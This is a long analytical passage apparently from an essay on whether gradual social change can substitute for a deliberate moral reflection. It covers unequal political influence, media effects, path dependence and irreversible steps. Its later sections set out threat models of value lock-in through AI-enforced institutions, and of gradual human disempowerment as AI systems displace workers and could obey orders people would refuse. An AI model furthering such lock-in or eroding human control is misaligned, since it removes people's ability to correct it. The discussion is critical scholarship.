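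Nobody knows whether reflection would diverge like this. Assadi lists reasons why it might not. Many apparent disagreements about values are disagreements about facts, which better social science could resolve. If there are moral truths that reason can reach, people might converge on them as physicists do on the laws of nature. Even without such truths, people's values might turn out alike once they had corrected their mistakes. Forethought expects that advanced AI will let people run vast numbers of simulated reflections from different starting points, which could partly test whether reflection converges. If most of these reflections rejected the same practice, that would be better evidence against it than the result of any one procedure.

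If reflection has no unique endpoint, Ord has to fall back on conciliation between views. But this helps defenders of gradual change less than they might think, because they can no longer claim that their process leads to the same place that reflection would have reached. Gradual change becomes one procedure among many, and its results depend on accidents such as who won a war. Someone who objects to an assembly because its agenda would shape its conclusions should be at least as troubled by the influence of such accidents.

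Defenders can also point out that people examine many inherited values and keep them. A woman who learns that she values honesty only because of her parents' teaching will rarely give it up. She can see how honesty helps her friendships and how lies have harmed her, and those are good reasons to keep the value however she came by it.

She still judges honesty partly by other values she inherited, so her approval has some of the same weakness as approval after the fact. Her approval counts for more if the examination could have led her to reject the value. People sometimes reject what they were brought up to accept, as John Newton did with the slave trade. Yet many Britons in 1750 could have examined the trade, found that it brought cheap sugar and employed sailors, and approved of it with a clear conscience. They might have reasoned carefully, but they would not have heard from anyone who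 had been taken across the Atlantic in chains.

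## Whose values count in gradual change

Some Britons in 1750 approved of the slave trade without hearing from anyone it had enslaved, though the enslaved had the most at stake. Critics of gradual value change think such people are left out all the time, because some people's values carry far more weight than others' in politics, markets and the media. If they are right, the third premise of the substitute view, that gradual change counts people's views well enough, is doubtful.

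Making people's values count can mean giving people equal influence, an equal chance to be heard, or the freedom to dissent and leave. Suppose a town votes 90 to 10 to close its shops on Sundays. The ten had equal influence because every vote counted the same. They had an equal chance to be heard if they could make their case before the vote. They are free to dissent and leave if they can shop in the next town or move there.

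Critics usually want equal influence. Edmundson (2015), in *Roll Over, De Tocqueville*, quotes the philosopher John Rawls, who thought constitutional governments had failed to secure the "fair value" of political liberty. Even if everyone has the same right to vote and speak, when private donors pay for parties and elections, the donors' wishes limit which measures anyone proposes.

### Affluent and average Americans

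The best-known evidence comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about whether people favoured a proposed change in national policy, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. From the answers they estimated support among people in the middle of the income scale and people richer than 90 per cent of the population, whom they called average citizens and economic elites respectively. They also scored the positions of 43 interest groups.

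Bashir (2015) reprints their main results in a critical review. A larger coefficient means that policy followed the group more closely:

| Group | Coefficient when considered alone | Coefficient when all three are considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens' preferences predict policy when considered alone, but their coefficient falls almost to zero when the model accounts for the other groups. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence and get the policies they want only when richer people want them too.

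In the same data, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the Rich Win?* that majorities of middle-income and rich people agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 policies, about 90 per cent. On the other 185, the rich won 98 times and the middle 87 times, a difference that chance could easily explain. But changes that only the rich wanted happened 37 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for changes that only the middle wanted. The political scientist Peter Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle class.

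This agreement is reassuring about results but does not settle who has influence. Someone who gets her way only because a richer neighbour wants the same thing has no influence, and she would lose out if they disagreed.

Bashir points out that the model explains only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Even when neither income group favoured a change, it happened 23 per cent of the time, so most of what decides American policy lies outside the model. His main objection held up less well. He simulated data in which average citizens had substantial influence, and reported that Gilens and Page's method would estimate that influence as near zero more than 20 per cent of the time. Gilens replied that Bashir had discarded about 95 per cent of his simulated datasets, keeping those in which average citizens looked unusually weak. Once Gilens removed that filter and corrected another error,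 the method went wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

A more serious criticism appeared in May 2026. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, examined a method that Gilens had used in earlier work and many others had copied. To separate the groups' influence, researchers looked only at policies on which the groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points.

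A reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog gave a simple example of how this can mislead. Suppose a government gives the rich and the poor equal weight, so a policy's chance of passing is the average of its support in the two groups. A policy supported by 30 per cent of the poor and 70 per cent of the rich has a 50 per cent chance, and so does one with those percentages reversed. Someone who studies only these two policies will see the poor's support more than double without changing the policy's chance of passing, and conclude that the poor are powerless.

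In Gilens's data, policies that the rich liked more than the poor did were more likely to pass, whatever the level of support. These policies also tended to have low support among the poor, so the poor's opposition seemed to make no difference. Enns simulated 1,000 datasets in which people at the 10th and 90th income percentiles had equal influence. The usual method still gave coefficients of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the rich, almost the same as the 0.02 and 0.46 that Gilens found in the real data.

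Correcting the error does not show that the poor have influence. When Enns simulated a government that followed only the rich, the poor still appeared to have influence under the corrected method, because rich and poor people have such similar opinions. He thinks the method in Gilens and Page's 2014 paper is no better, since its results depend on a guess about how much the groups' survey errors overlap. He concludes only that policy follows the public as a whole about as closely as it follows business groups.

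In their exchange, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires ...”?* (2026), Gelman asked Enns whether this changes the political conclusion much. Gelman found it hard to imagine that influence doesn't rise a lot between the 90th percentile and the very top. Enns agreed, but the surveys cannot show it. A family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. Gilens and Page's data therefore no longer support the claim that average Americans have no influence, and the data could never measure the influence of billionaires.

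### Other countries and other advantages

Studies elsewhere mostly point the same way as Gilens and Page. Researchers pooled nearly 2,000 survey questions from Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden and found that policy followed middle-income people about half as closely as it followed the affluent, and the poor about a quarter as closely. When they kept only the policies on which the groups clearly disagreed, the influence of the middle and the poor disappeared, but Enns criticises this step, so the result adds little. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, which covers about 3,000 proposals in thirty European countries over almost forty years, also found that governments were more likely to carry out policies the rich supported, but only slightly.

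Several of these countries have cheap or publicly funded election campaigns, so donations cannot fully explain even a slight edge there. *Poor choices?* (2025) examines whether the way people vote contributes to the gap, and notes that the gap's causes remain unclear. Income may also be a proxy for something else. *The economic and cultural dimensions of unequal policy representation* (2025) compares income with education in 43 countries and finds that both produce unequal representation.

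If education brings influence, this matters especially for moral questions, on which people with and without degrees often disagree. In Branham and colleagues' data, most rich people favoured access to the abortion pill RU-486, most middle-income people opposed it, and the government allowed it. Supporters of abortion rights may welcome that result, but they cannot cite it as a case of equal influence. The second premise of the substitute view, that change corrects moral errors, can hold in cases where the third fails.

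### Votes with money

Markets are not designed to give people equal influence, since a person's wants count in proportion to what they can spend. Suppose a town of 100 people has one empty plot of land. Ten residents have $1,000 each and would each pay $300 to turn it into a golf course. The other ninety have $50 each and would each pay $20 for a public garden. The golfers offer $3,000 and the gardeners $1,800, so the owner sells to the golfers. The garden would win a vote by 90 to 10. The gardeners also offered a larger share of their money, 40 per cent against 30, so by that measure they cared more.

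The imbalance in the world economy is larger. The World Inequality Report estimated that in 2021 the richest tenth of people received 52 per cent of all income and the poorest half received 8.5 per cent, so on average a person in the richest tenth could outbid about thirty people in the poorest half combined.

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known reply in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). In a vote, a minority has to accept what the majority wants, but in a market everybody can buy a tie of the colour they like. If the same town has one canteen and votes on a single menu, its five vegetarians lose by 95 to 5. But if a cook can make all five a vegetarian dish for $30 and they will pay $8 each, the cook earns $10 and they eat as they think right, without persuading anybody. Religious minorities keep their butchers, schools and newspapers in much the same way.

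*Does Rising Income Inequality Threaten Democracy?*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, similarly argues that one person's success in a market can benefit others, whereas politicians have limited attention, so more for one group means less for another. But this defence of markets works only for goods like ties and lunches, whose supply can grow and which each buyer can choose separately. Land is limited, and people cannot choose their laws separately, so a planter in Jamaica and an abolitionist in Manchester could not each have the law on slavery that suited them.

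The defence also assumes that the minority has some money. If the five vegetarians had only $2 each, the cook would lose $20 by serving them, so their freedom to eat differently would be of little use to them.

### Who makes the stories

People also pick up norms from films, broadcasts and books, which relatively few people make. Robert Jensen and Emily Oster studied the arrival of cable television in Indian villages, where it brought soap operas about well-off city families in which women were better educated and had more freedom. Interviewers visited the same households in 180 places each year from 2001 to 2003, while cable reached 21 of them. Where cable arrived, women became less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife and less likely to want their next child to be a boy. They also had more say in household decisions and fewer pregnancies. Within about two years, between 45 and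 70 per cent of the gap between rural and urban attitudes had closed.

Some women may have learned only what city people expect them to say, but that makes the fall in pregnancies harder to explain. Villages that got cable early might also have been changing already, though Jensen and Oster found no sign of this in the years before cable arrived.

Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea found a similar effect in Brazil, where one private network, Globo, made nearly all the popular soap operas. In the soap operas it showed between 1965 and 1999, 72 per cent of the main female characters under 50 had no children and another 21 per cent had one. Women in areas that received Globo's signal had fewer children than women elsewhere, and the effect was strongest among poorer women. The writers probably gave their heroines small families for the sake of the plot, but they influenced a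 decision that millions of viewers thought of as private.

Programmes can also change norms without changing convictions. The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck had some communities in Rwanda listen for a year to a radio soap opera about reconciliation, and others to one about health. The reconciliation programme changed listeners' ideas of how people in their community ought to behave, and some of their behaviour, but hardly changed their personal beliefs. Radio had been used for the opposite purpose in 1994, when a station run by Hutu extremists urged its listeners to kill Tutsi.

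The people who decide what to broadcast are few and unrepresentative. A 2003 study of 97 countries found that governments or private families owned the largest media firms almost everywhere. Language adds to the imbalance. More than half of the translations in UNESCO's index are from English, while by a common estimate only about 3 per cent of the books published in the United States are translations. An American novelist can therefore reach readers in Pakistan far more easily than a Pakistani novelist can reach Americans. The chatbots that many people now consult also give answers that match some groups' opinions better than others'.

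Viewers choose what to watch, and influence runs in more than one direction, since Nigerian films and Korean dramas have foreign audiences. Indian villagers could not broadcast their own soap operas to Delhi, so their influence was unequal. But the old norms had also left out wives in villages where many people thought it acceptable for a husband to beat his wife, and the programmes may have reflected these women's interests better than their neighbours' views did.

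### Those who cannot take part

Animals and future people cannot vote, buy, broadcast or protest, so their interests affect what a society values only if somebody else cares about them.

How much that concern achieves depends on whether people act on it by voting or by shopping. In 2016 about 78 per cent of voters in Massachusetts supported a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces, when only about a tenth of the hens in the United States lived outside cages. Some voters may not have thought about prices, but the two choices also differ. A shopper who buys cage-free eggs pays more and spares a hen or two, whereas a voter who supports a ban knows that everyone else will have to pay more as well. In either case the result depends on how many people care, not on how much the hens suffer. If a tenth of shoppers insist on cage-free eggs, about a tenth of the hens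 leave their cages, whether caged hens suffer slightly or terribly.

Human concern is also selective. Many countries punish people for treating a dog in ways that are routine on pig farms, although nobody has shown that pigs suffer less.

The further in the future people live, the less their interests count in decisions made today. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, damage worth $1 million in 200 years' time is worth about $2,700 today. That calculation is reasonable if a company that causes the damage puts $2,700 aside and its successors pay the victims. But the victims are not yet alive to demand payment, so the company can keep the money. Parents and grandparents speak for the next two generations or so, but only the few people with a general concern for the future speak for those who come later.

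AI systems are a harder case, because nobody knows whether they have interests. Unlike hens, they can describe themselves, but their developers train them in how to do it. A model's claim to have feelings, or to have none, is therefore weak evidence. People will need some other way to find out whether any of these systems have interests, and the companies that own the systems have a financial reason to prefer one answer.

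### Whether a convened reflection would be fairer

A defender of gradual change can reply that a convened reflection would also leave people out, and that its organisers would decide whom by choosing the members, the agenda and the language. An assembly that worked only in English would exclude about four in five people, and interpreters would help only speakers of the languages they covered.

Drawing members by lot would take the choice of people out of the organisers' hands, but it would leave them the agenda. Suppose an assembly must choose whether to put present people, future people or animals first, and three equal blocs rank them like this:

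| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Present people | Future people | Animals |
| B | Future people | Animals | Present people |
| C | Animals | Present people | Future people |

Two of the three blocs prefer present people to future people, two prefer future people to animals, and two prefer animals to present people. If the chair puts present people against future people and then the winner against animals, animals win. If the first vote is between future people and animals, present people win, and if it is between animals and present people, future people win. The chair therefore decides the result by choosing the order of the votes, even though every member has an equal vote.

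*Dahl: Is Minority Domination Inevitable?* (2014), a blog post on a chapter by the political scientist Robert Dahl, reports his view that even in nominally democratic organisations a few people decide and the rest go along. But he thought writers who concluded that a minority always rules had overlooked the competition between organisations. The sociologist Robert Michels, for instance, had studied the inner workings of a single German party, whereas voters can choose among several. A single world assembly would be more like Michels's party than like a country with rival parties, since people who disliked its leaders would have no other assembly to turn to.

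This is a strong argument against giving one body the final word, but a weaker one against a body that only advises, because newspapers, parties and voters can still reject its advice. Control of the agenda is a problem in ordinary politics too. Gilens and Page could study only policies that surveys had asked about, so their data left out any proposal that the powerful had kept out of public discussion.

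People who call gradual change unfair mostly mean that some people have more influence than others, and they are right, though how much more is in doubt. A convened reflection does not give people equal influence either, because those who do not take part have almost none. The best argument for it is that it can give people an equal chance to be heard. Its organisers can pay poor members to attend, call witnesses whom no newspaper would interview, and require members to hear the case for animals or future people before they vote. Ord's public conversation, which anybody may join, is an attempt at this kind of inclusion.

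Defenders of markets and custom rely mainly on the freedom to dissent and leave. Friedman's customers can buy different ties without agreeing on one, and Hayek's rule-breaker can put up with the neighbours' disapproval. In religion, food and family life, this freedom often protects a minority better than one vote in eight billion would, as long as its members are able to use it. It doesn't protect people when one group's choice changes the conditions for everyone. People who object to a warmer climate cannot escape it by moving. Similarly, if the first settlers of other star systems spread one set of values across the galaxy, those who disagree can protect themselves only by having a say before the settlers leave.

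## Irreversible steps that pass unnoticed

The fourth premise of the substitute view is that people can undo the mistakes of gradual change. Irreversible steps threaten this premise more when nobody recognises them as final at the time. Everyone would notice the first settlers leaving for another star, so people could at least argue about it beforehand.

### How accidents become permanent

In a path-dependent process, early and perhaps accidental events have lasting effects on the outcome. A simple example is an urn studied by the mathematician George Pólya. It starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats the process.

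The first two draws are both red with probability 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. They are both blue with the same probability, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After any number of draws, every possible mixture is equally likely. Before the first draw, the final share of red balls is as likely to be about 5 per cent as about 50 or 95 per cent.

The share of red balls nevertheless settles down gradually, and no single draw decides the result. After three red draws in a row, the urn holds four red balls and one blue, and the final share of red will be 80 per cent on average. After 1,000 draws, one more ball changes the share by at most a tenth of a percentage point, and the final share will usually be within three percentage points of the share at that point.

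Under neutral copying, newcomers replace the people they copied, so a village's values keep drifting at random until everyone holds the same view. The urn differs because its balls are never removed. Values behave more like the urn when people build them into laws, cities and scriptures that outlast their makers.

In 1989 the economist Brian Arthur published a model in which people have good reasons for every choice. Two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive in random order. Half of the users get 10 from A and 8 from B, and the other half get the reverse. Everyone also gets 0.1 for each person already using the technology they choose. At first people buy the one they prefer, but if chance puts A more than 20 users ahead, newcomers who prefer B also do better with A, and nobody buys B again. With these numbers, it takes about 440 users on average before all newcomers choose the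 same technology, and A and B are equally likely to win.

The winning technology can also be the worse one. In one of Arthur's examples, A is worth 10 to its first user and B is worth 4, but B improves three times as fast with use. Everyone takes A, since nobody wants to go first and get 4. After fifty users A is worth 15, and B would have been worth 19. Many norms, including the one that kept officers duelling, work like this, because a norm is easier to keep when other people keep it.

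### The keyboard dispute

The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that the standard English keyboard was a real case of this kind. Typewriter makers in the 1870s arranged the keys partly to stop the metal arms from jamming. Typists learned the layout, offices bought machines that typists could use, and new typists trained on the machines that offices had. David thought this kept the QWERTY layout in place long after jamming stopped being a problem, although August Dvorak had patented a rival in 1936. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which suggested that faster typing on Dvorak's layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

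Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that this evidence was poor. The Navy had not made a fair comparison, and Dvorak himself was probably involved in the tests. A more careful government study in 1956 found that typists who switched to Dvorak did no better than QWERTY typists who had the same amount of extra practice. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that accidents shape outcomes, but an accident may do no harm, or may be recognizable as a mistake only in hindsight. Showing that ordinary choice failed requires proof that a better option was available at the time and worth the cost of switching, and they found hardly any proven cases. They argued that such cases should be rare because anyone who sees a much better standard can profit by paying people to adopt it.

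This reply works well for keyboards but poorly for values. Nobody can own a better norm and charge for it. There is also no test that settles moral arguments the way typing speed can settle arguments about keyboards, so proven cases of harmful moral lock-in would be rare even if such lock-in were common.

Railways are a more hopeful example. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička 2026) uses them to illustrate how lock-in often results less from technical merit than from sunk costs, routines and small events. Parliament settled Britain's contest between rival track widths with an Act of 1846. The Union's victory in the Civil War then hastened the spread of the same width in the United States, where more than twenty had been in use. Yet in 1886, once southern companies had agreed on a date, their workers moved the rails on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days. No company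 could afford to change its track width alone, but it was fairly easy for them to change together. Path dependence therefore doesn't undermine the fourth premise where people can still coordinate and know that they need to.

### The self-torturer

Kahn's railway passengers went wrong because each decided separately, but a person deciding alone can go wrong too, as the philosopher Warren Quinn showed with a puzzle published in 1990. As *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011) describes it, a man wears an electrical device with 1,001 settings, numbered 0 to 1,000. Each step up raises the current too little for him to feel the difference, but some settings would cause him excruciating pain. He receives $10,000 for every step, according to The Varsity's *What's a self-torturer to do?* (2009). He may go up one step a week, and he can never permanently return to a lower setting.

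Every week the self-torturer compares the next setting with his present one, feels no difference and takes the money. If he continues to the end, he will have $10 million but be in agony, and he would gladly return it all to go back to 0. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) explains that his preferences are intransitive. For the money, he may prefer setting 51 to setting 4, and 103 to 51, yet still prefer 4 to 103. Quinn thought most people resemble this man, for instance when they eat one more bite or smoke one more cigarette.

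Philosophers disagree about what the self-torturer should do. Quinn thought the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, examines that kind of answer by asking when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, accepts that each advance would satisfy the man's preferences better than staying put, but argues that he sometimes ought to stay put anyway.

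A simpler answer is that a step he cannot feel still harms him. If the pain at setting n were as bad as losing 15 × n² dollars, the first step would do him only $15 worth of harm, and he would do best to stop at about setting 333, some $1.7 million better off than when he began. At setting 1,000 he would be $5 million worse off. Neighbouring settings always feel the same to him, so he can discover this only by comparing each setting with 0.

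Quinn's self-torturer has an advantage over a society. Once a week he can compare all the settings, so he knows what lies ahead, and he still gets into trouble. A country that gives its police one more power each year cannot try out the result of thirty such years beforehand. A society's choices also involve many people, and *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997) connects Quinn's puzzle with the older one about acts that do imperceptible harm to each of a great many people. So even if humanity could think and act as a single agent, as Ord hopes, it would still have to set limits before it reached them.

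### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why an irreversible step deserves extra caution when people may later learn something relevant to the decision. They were writing about land development, such as flooding a valley that can't be turned back into wilderness, but the reasoning applies to any such step.

Suppose a step is worth +10 if people's present values are right and −20 if they are wrong, and people are 70 per cent sure their values are right. They could act now, or give up 2 to find out first and act only if their values are right.

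| Choice | If present values are right (70%) | If they are wrong (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the irreversible step now | +10 | −20 | +1 |
| Find out first, at a cost of 2 | +8 | −2 | +5 |
| Take a version that people could undo, for a total loss of 3 | +10 | −3 | +6.1 |

The irreversible step looks worth taking because its expected value is positive, but the expected value of waiting is four higher. If people could easily undo a mistake, they would do better to go ahead and learn from the result, as Popper advised. The argument for delay therefore depends on the loss being permanent.

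The case for waiting also depends on learning something from the inquiry. If the inquiry were right only 69 per cent of the time, waiting would be no better than acting at once. If a rival might take the same step in the meantime, waiting remains the better choice until the chance of that passes two in three, and this threshold is lower if the rival would do it worse.

Arrow and Fisher's argument supports delaying irreversible steps, which people can do without organizing a long reflection. A defender of the substitute view could accept the delay and expect ordinary politics and culture to supply the answer. But this works only if gradual change is moral learning. If values merely drift while people wait, a later generation will be just as confident and no better informed, and people will have given up the benefits of acting sooner for nothing.

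### How values could stop changing

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that several such permanent steps are fairly likely within the lifetimes of people now alive. He looks for events that could easily have gone otherwise, and whose effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime and predictably make the future better or worse. He does not rely on the idea of a state that society cannot leave, because rulers who could change course but never will may fix the future just as firmly.

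MacAskill argues that history's upheavals so far do not show that nothing lasts. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest. He thinks two causes of upheaval may end. One is that people die and cannot fix their successors' values. The other is that unexpected events and outside rivals disrupt rulers' plans.

Technology could slow or stop cohort replacement, which changes opinion at a rate of r × (n − d). If people lived ten times as long, r, the share of adults replaced each year, would fall to about a tenth of its present level, and a change in opinion that now takes 27 years would take about 270. A ruler who never died would never have to hand over power. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his own mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. If parents or governments could also choose the values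 of the people and AI systems they create, newcomers would agree with those they replaced, and the gap n − d would close. Adults could still change their minds, as many Americans did about same-sex marriage. But people may one day be able to modify their own beliefs directly, and a zealot could then make his faith immune to evidence.

Three more of MacAskill's mechanisms would keep disruption out:

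- **AI-enforced institutions.** These require artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially any mental work people can. A government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it authority over the police and the army, and store copies in several places. If later versions seemed to stray, officials could reload the original and ask it, as if the American founders could come back to rule on every case.
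- **Concentrated power.** A world dictator would have no rivals and would never have to listen to an opposing argument.
- **Space settlement.** If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles it first may keep it for good. MacAskill thinks this could come soon after an explosion in AI capabilities, because sending small craft to every star in the galaxy would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's output.

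The point of no return could come well before any of these technologies exists. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its position for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, and then uses those twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The argument works only if the risk of losing power shrinks at every stage. If each stage carried a 10 per cent risk, only about 12 per cent of such governments would survive twenty stages. If the risk began at 10 per cent and halved each time, about 81 per cent would survive forever. People living under either kind of government would see no difference in the first ten years.

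MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If the future could only be excellent or worthless, with even odds, a fall of a third would shift the odds to about 79 to 21 in favor of one outcome or the other. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI systems disempowering humanity.

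This is a personal judgement, and he says he is not confident that the events behind it will happen. It relies on rapid progress in AI. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance at more than one in three that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly produce better AI systems, begins within ten years. A fall in variance is also not necessarily a loss, since it could happen because the excellent future became more likely. Longer lives could slow moral change, but they might also let people learn more from their mistakes. The estimate is therefore better evidence that the stakes are high than that any of these steps would be bad.

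Goldstein and Salib object that the best technical argument for AI-enforced lock-in, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, assumes one institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. No such institution has ever existed, and elections, separated powers and individual rights are meant to prevent one. They doubt that groups who share power under such rules would agree to give it up. This is a fair challenge to the idea of a world constitution. MacAskill also describes lock-in within single countries and through AI-enforced treaties. Neither would need a dominant power, though a single country's values would shape the long-term future only if it kept a stable share of power.

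A reader of Forethought's summary wondered whether immortal rulers or AI institutions with conflicting values would keep fighting, so that selection continued as it does in nature. This could happen as long as attackers sometimes win. MacAskill acknowledges that castles and trenches favoured defenders only for a time, and his argument for a permanent stalemate between star systems relies on guesses about technology that nobody has.

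### Gradual disempowerment

Many of MacAskill's mechanisms need someone who wants to hold on to power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of their future although nobody planned it and no AI system seized anything. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly serve people. People steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, but these systems also depend on people's work and thought.
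2. As AI systems become better and cheaper than people at more kinds of work, firms and states that keep relying on people will lose to those that do not.
3. The less an institution needs people, the less reason it has to serve them, and the less they can do to make it.
4. A loss of influence in one area makes it harder to keep influence in the others.
5. In the end people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and have no way to recover.

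In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumers do about 70 per cent of the spending. If wages disappeared, most people would lose their main source of money and, with it, their say over what the economy produces. AI could start to replace workers before it was ready to do their jobs. If students expect AI to do accounting, few will train as accountants, and firms will then have to use AI.

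Governments have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. If 90 of every 100 pounds of revenue come from people's work, a strike that halves that work costs the government 45 pounds, but if only 10 do, it costs 5. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, while AI systems in their place might obey it. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that needs its people less to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil money and so can neglect their citizens.

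Cultures have also depended on people, because an ideology that ruined everyone who believed it tended to die out with them. Hanson thinks this limit on bad values has already weakened. AI systems could keep repeating and improving such an ideology whether or not it harmed anyone.

Kulveit and colleagues think that the obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, would shift the burden from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend on the government for their living, but the government would no longer depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

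If they are right, this would be a worse problem for the substitute view than any single bad decision. Contention, in Anderson's sense, works only if it disrupts something the powerful need, as slaves' escapes and the sugar boycott did. If AI systems did the work and most of the buying, strikes and boycotts would disrupt very little. People would have lost the means by which gradual change corrected its worst errors, without ever agreeing to give it up.

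People could also keep the right to object to decisions but lose the skill to do so. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), Subramanyam Sahoo argues that institutions treat human judgement as a slow and costly bottleneck and increasingly hand decisions to AI. Sahoo argues that officials who no longer make these decisions forget how to judge them, and eventually nobody has the expertise or standing to contest one. Delegation need not have this effect. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for patterns of disempowerment in real use of AI systems, distinguishes mere deference from reliance that disempowers people by distorting their picture of reality or leading them to value judgements that are not authentically theirs.

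### Whether institutions would adapt

Goldstein and Salib reply that voters do not want to starve, so democracies will tax and redistribute on a large scale. People with money to spend will still shape what the economy makes, even if machines make it. They also reject the comparison with rentier states. The economist who developed that analysis was describing income from abroad that a few people collect, such as Gulf oil revenue. Taxes on privately owned AI would come from citizens, who could refuse to pay or shut down production. Norway has great oil wealth, yet its government is responsive. They think a democratic majority could easily expropriate even a company that owned all the AI.

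The reply is persuasive if many citizens own AI systems. If only a few do, then only a few people can threaten to stop production, and they may prefer a government that ignores everyone else. Expropriation also depends on elections that still bind politicians, and on police who will enforce a law against a company that may supply their own systems. Kulveit and colleagues ask why elections would continue to bind anyone, so assuming that they will does not answer the question.

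*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) compares income inequality before and after taxes and benefits, using Gini coefficients, which run from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has it all. In 2019, the coefficients before taxes and benefits were 0.505 in the United States, 0.508 in Britain and 0.512 in Finland. Afterwards they were 0.395, 0.366 and 0.273. Capitalist democracies with nearly equal market inequality can therefore choose very different results. But the paper's model builds on Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that the rich share their wealth to prevent revolt. If AI-equipped police made revolt hopeless, the model would predict an end to these concessions, except where workers had already secured them through votes and constitutional rights.

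Resistance could also come earlier. Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues for counting only the feedback that makes matters worse and treating people as onlookers. He cites the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811–12, the Swing rioters, who broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and the American screenwriters who won rules on the use of AI in 2023. Many workers threatened by AI are skilled professionals, who may organise more easily. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, which would let some countries learn from others' mistakes. His examples show that people will resist, though he notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed them.

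*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that power is more likely to pass to a few people than to nobody, because someone will own the machines and receive the income. If AI systems faithfully serve those who direct them, it is hard to see why the heads of a few states and companies would all let control slip away. The notes estimate that every human losing power despite faithful AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong goals. This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would be disempowered, but it offers little reassurance about the fourth premise, because the other eight billion people would still have lost the ability to correct the owners' mistakes.

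Another argument in the notes is that a slow process leaves time to respond, with help from AI systems. People do respond to slow problems when the harm becomes plain. But having 1,000 weeks did not help the self-torturer, and with gradual value change the harm would become plain only as people lost the power to act on it.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different doubt, that Kulveit and colleagues assume institutions already serve people well enough for their feedback to work. Where institutions don't, some people have less to lose than this argument implies. Hens and future generations never had any leverage, and their prospects would still depend on what the powerful happen to care about.

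### Which changes deserve caution

Irreversible change is common, as Hanson's example of the spread of cars showed, and a rule against all of it would stop ordinary life. Three criteria can identify the dangerous cases. The first is scope, meaning how many people a change affects and whether anyone remains outside it to offer a comparison. The second is duration, meaning how long the effects would last if nobody intervened. The third and most important is whether people would keep the means of correction, such as the ability to notice a mistake, complain about it safely and change course.

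| Change | Scope | Duration | Means of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard keyboard | Most typists | Over a century so far | Kept |
| The death of a valley's language | One community | Probably permanent | Kept, though nothing restores the language |
| America's constitutional ban on alcohol | One country | Thirteen years | Kept, so voters repealed it |
| Emancipation of slaves | Whole societies | Meant to be permanent | Extended to more people |
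| A constitution that AI systems enforce and nobody can amend | A country or the world | Perhaps indefinite | Lost |

In the earlier calculation, scope and duration set the size of the loss of 20, and the means of correction determine whether people can cut it to 3. Emancipation shows why permanence alone should not count against a change. Slaveholders could truthfully say that freeing people was hard to reverse, but emancipation gave those people a voice in correcting later mistakes. Giving women the vote did the same for them, and a convened pause would have been a poor reason to delay either change.

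The criteria can still miss a slow loss. If people applied them to one step at a time, every advance the self-torturer makes would pass. Comparing each result with the starting point, as experimentalists can, would help, but people would also have to decide beforehand where to stop. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the proportion of popular culture created by people. A country could, for instance, cap the share of police decisions made without human review and require a public debate before raising the cap.

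Any such limit will be somewhat arbitrary, like the setting at which the self-torturer should stop. A firm or ministry at the limit will always be able to say, often correctly, that one more step makes no difference. Under gradual change, nothing reliably counters this argument, because each firm, ministry and voter has to decide only about the next step.

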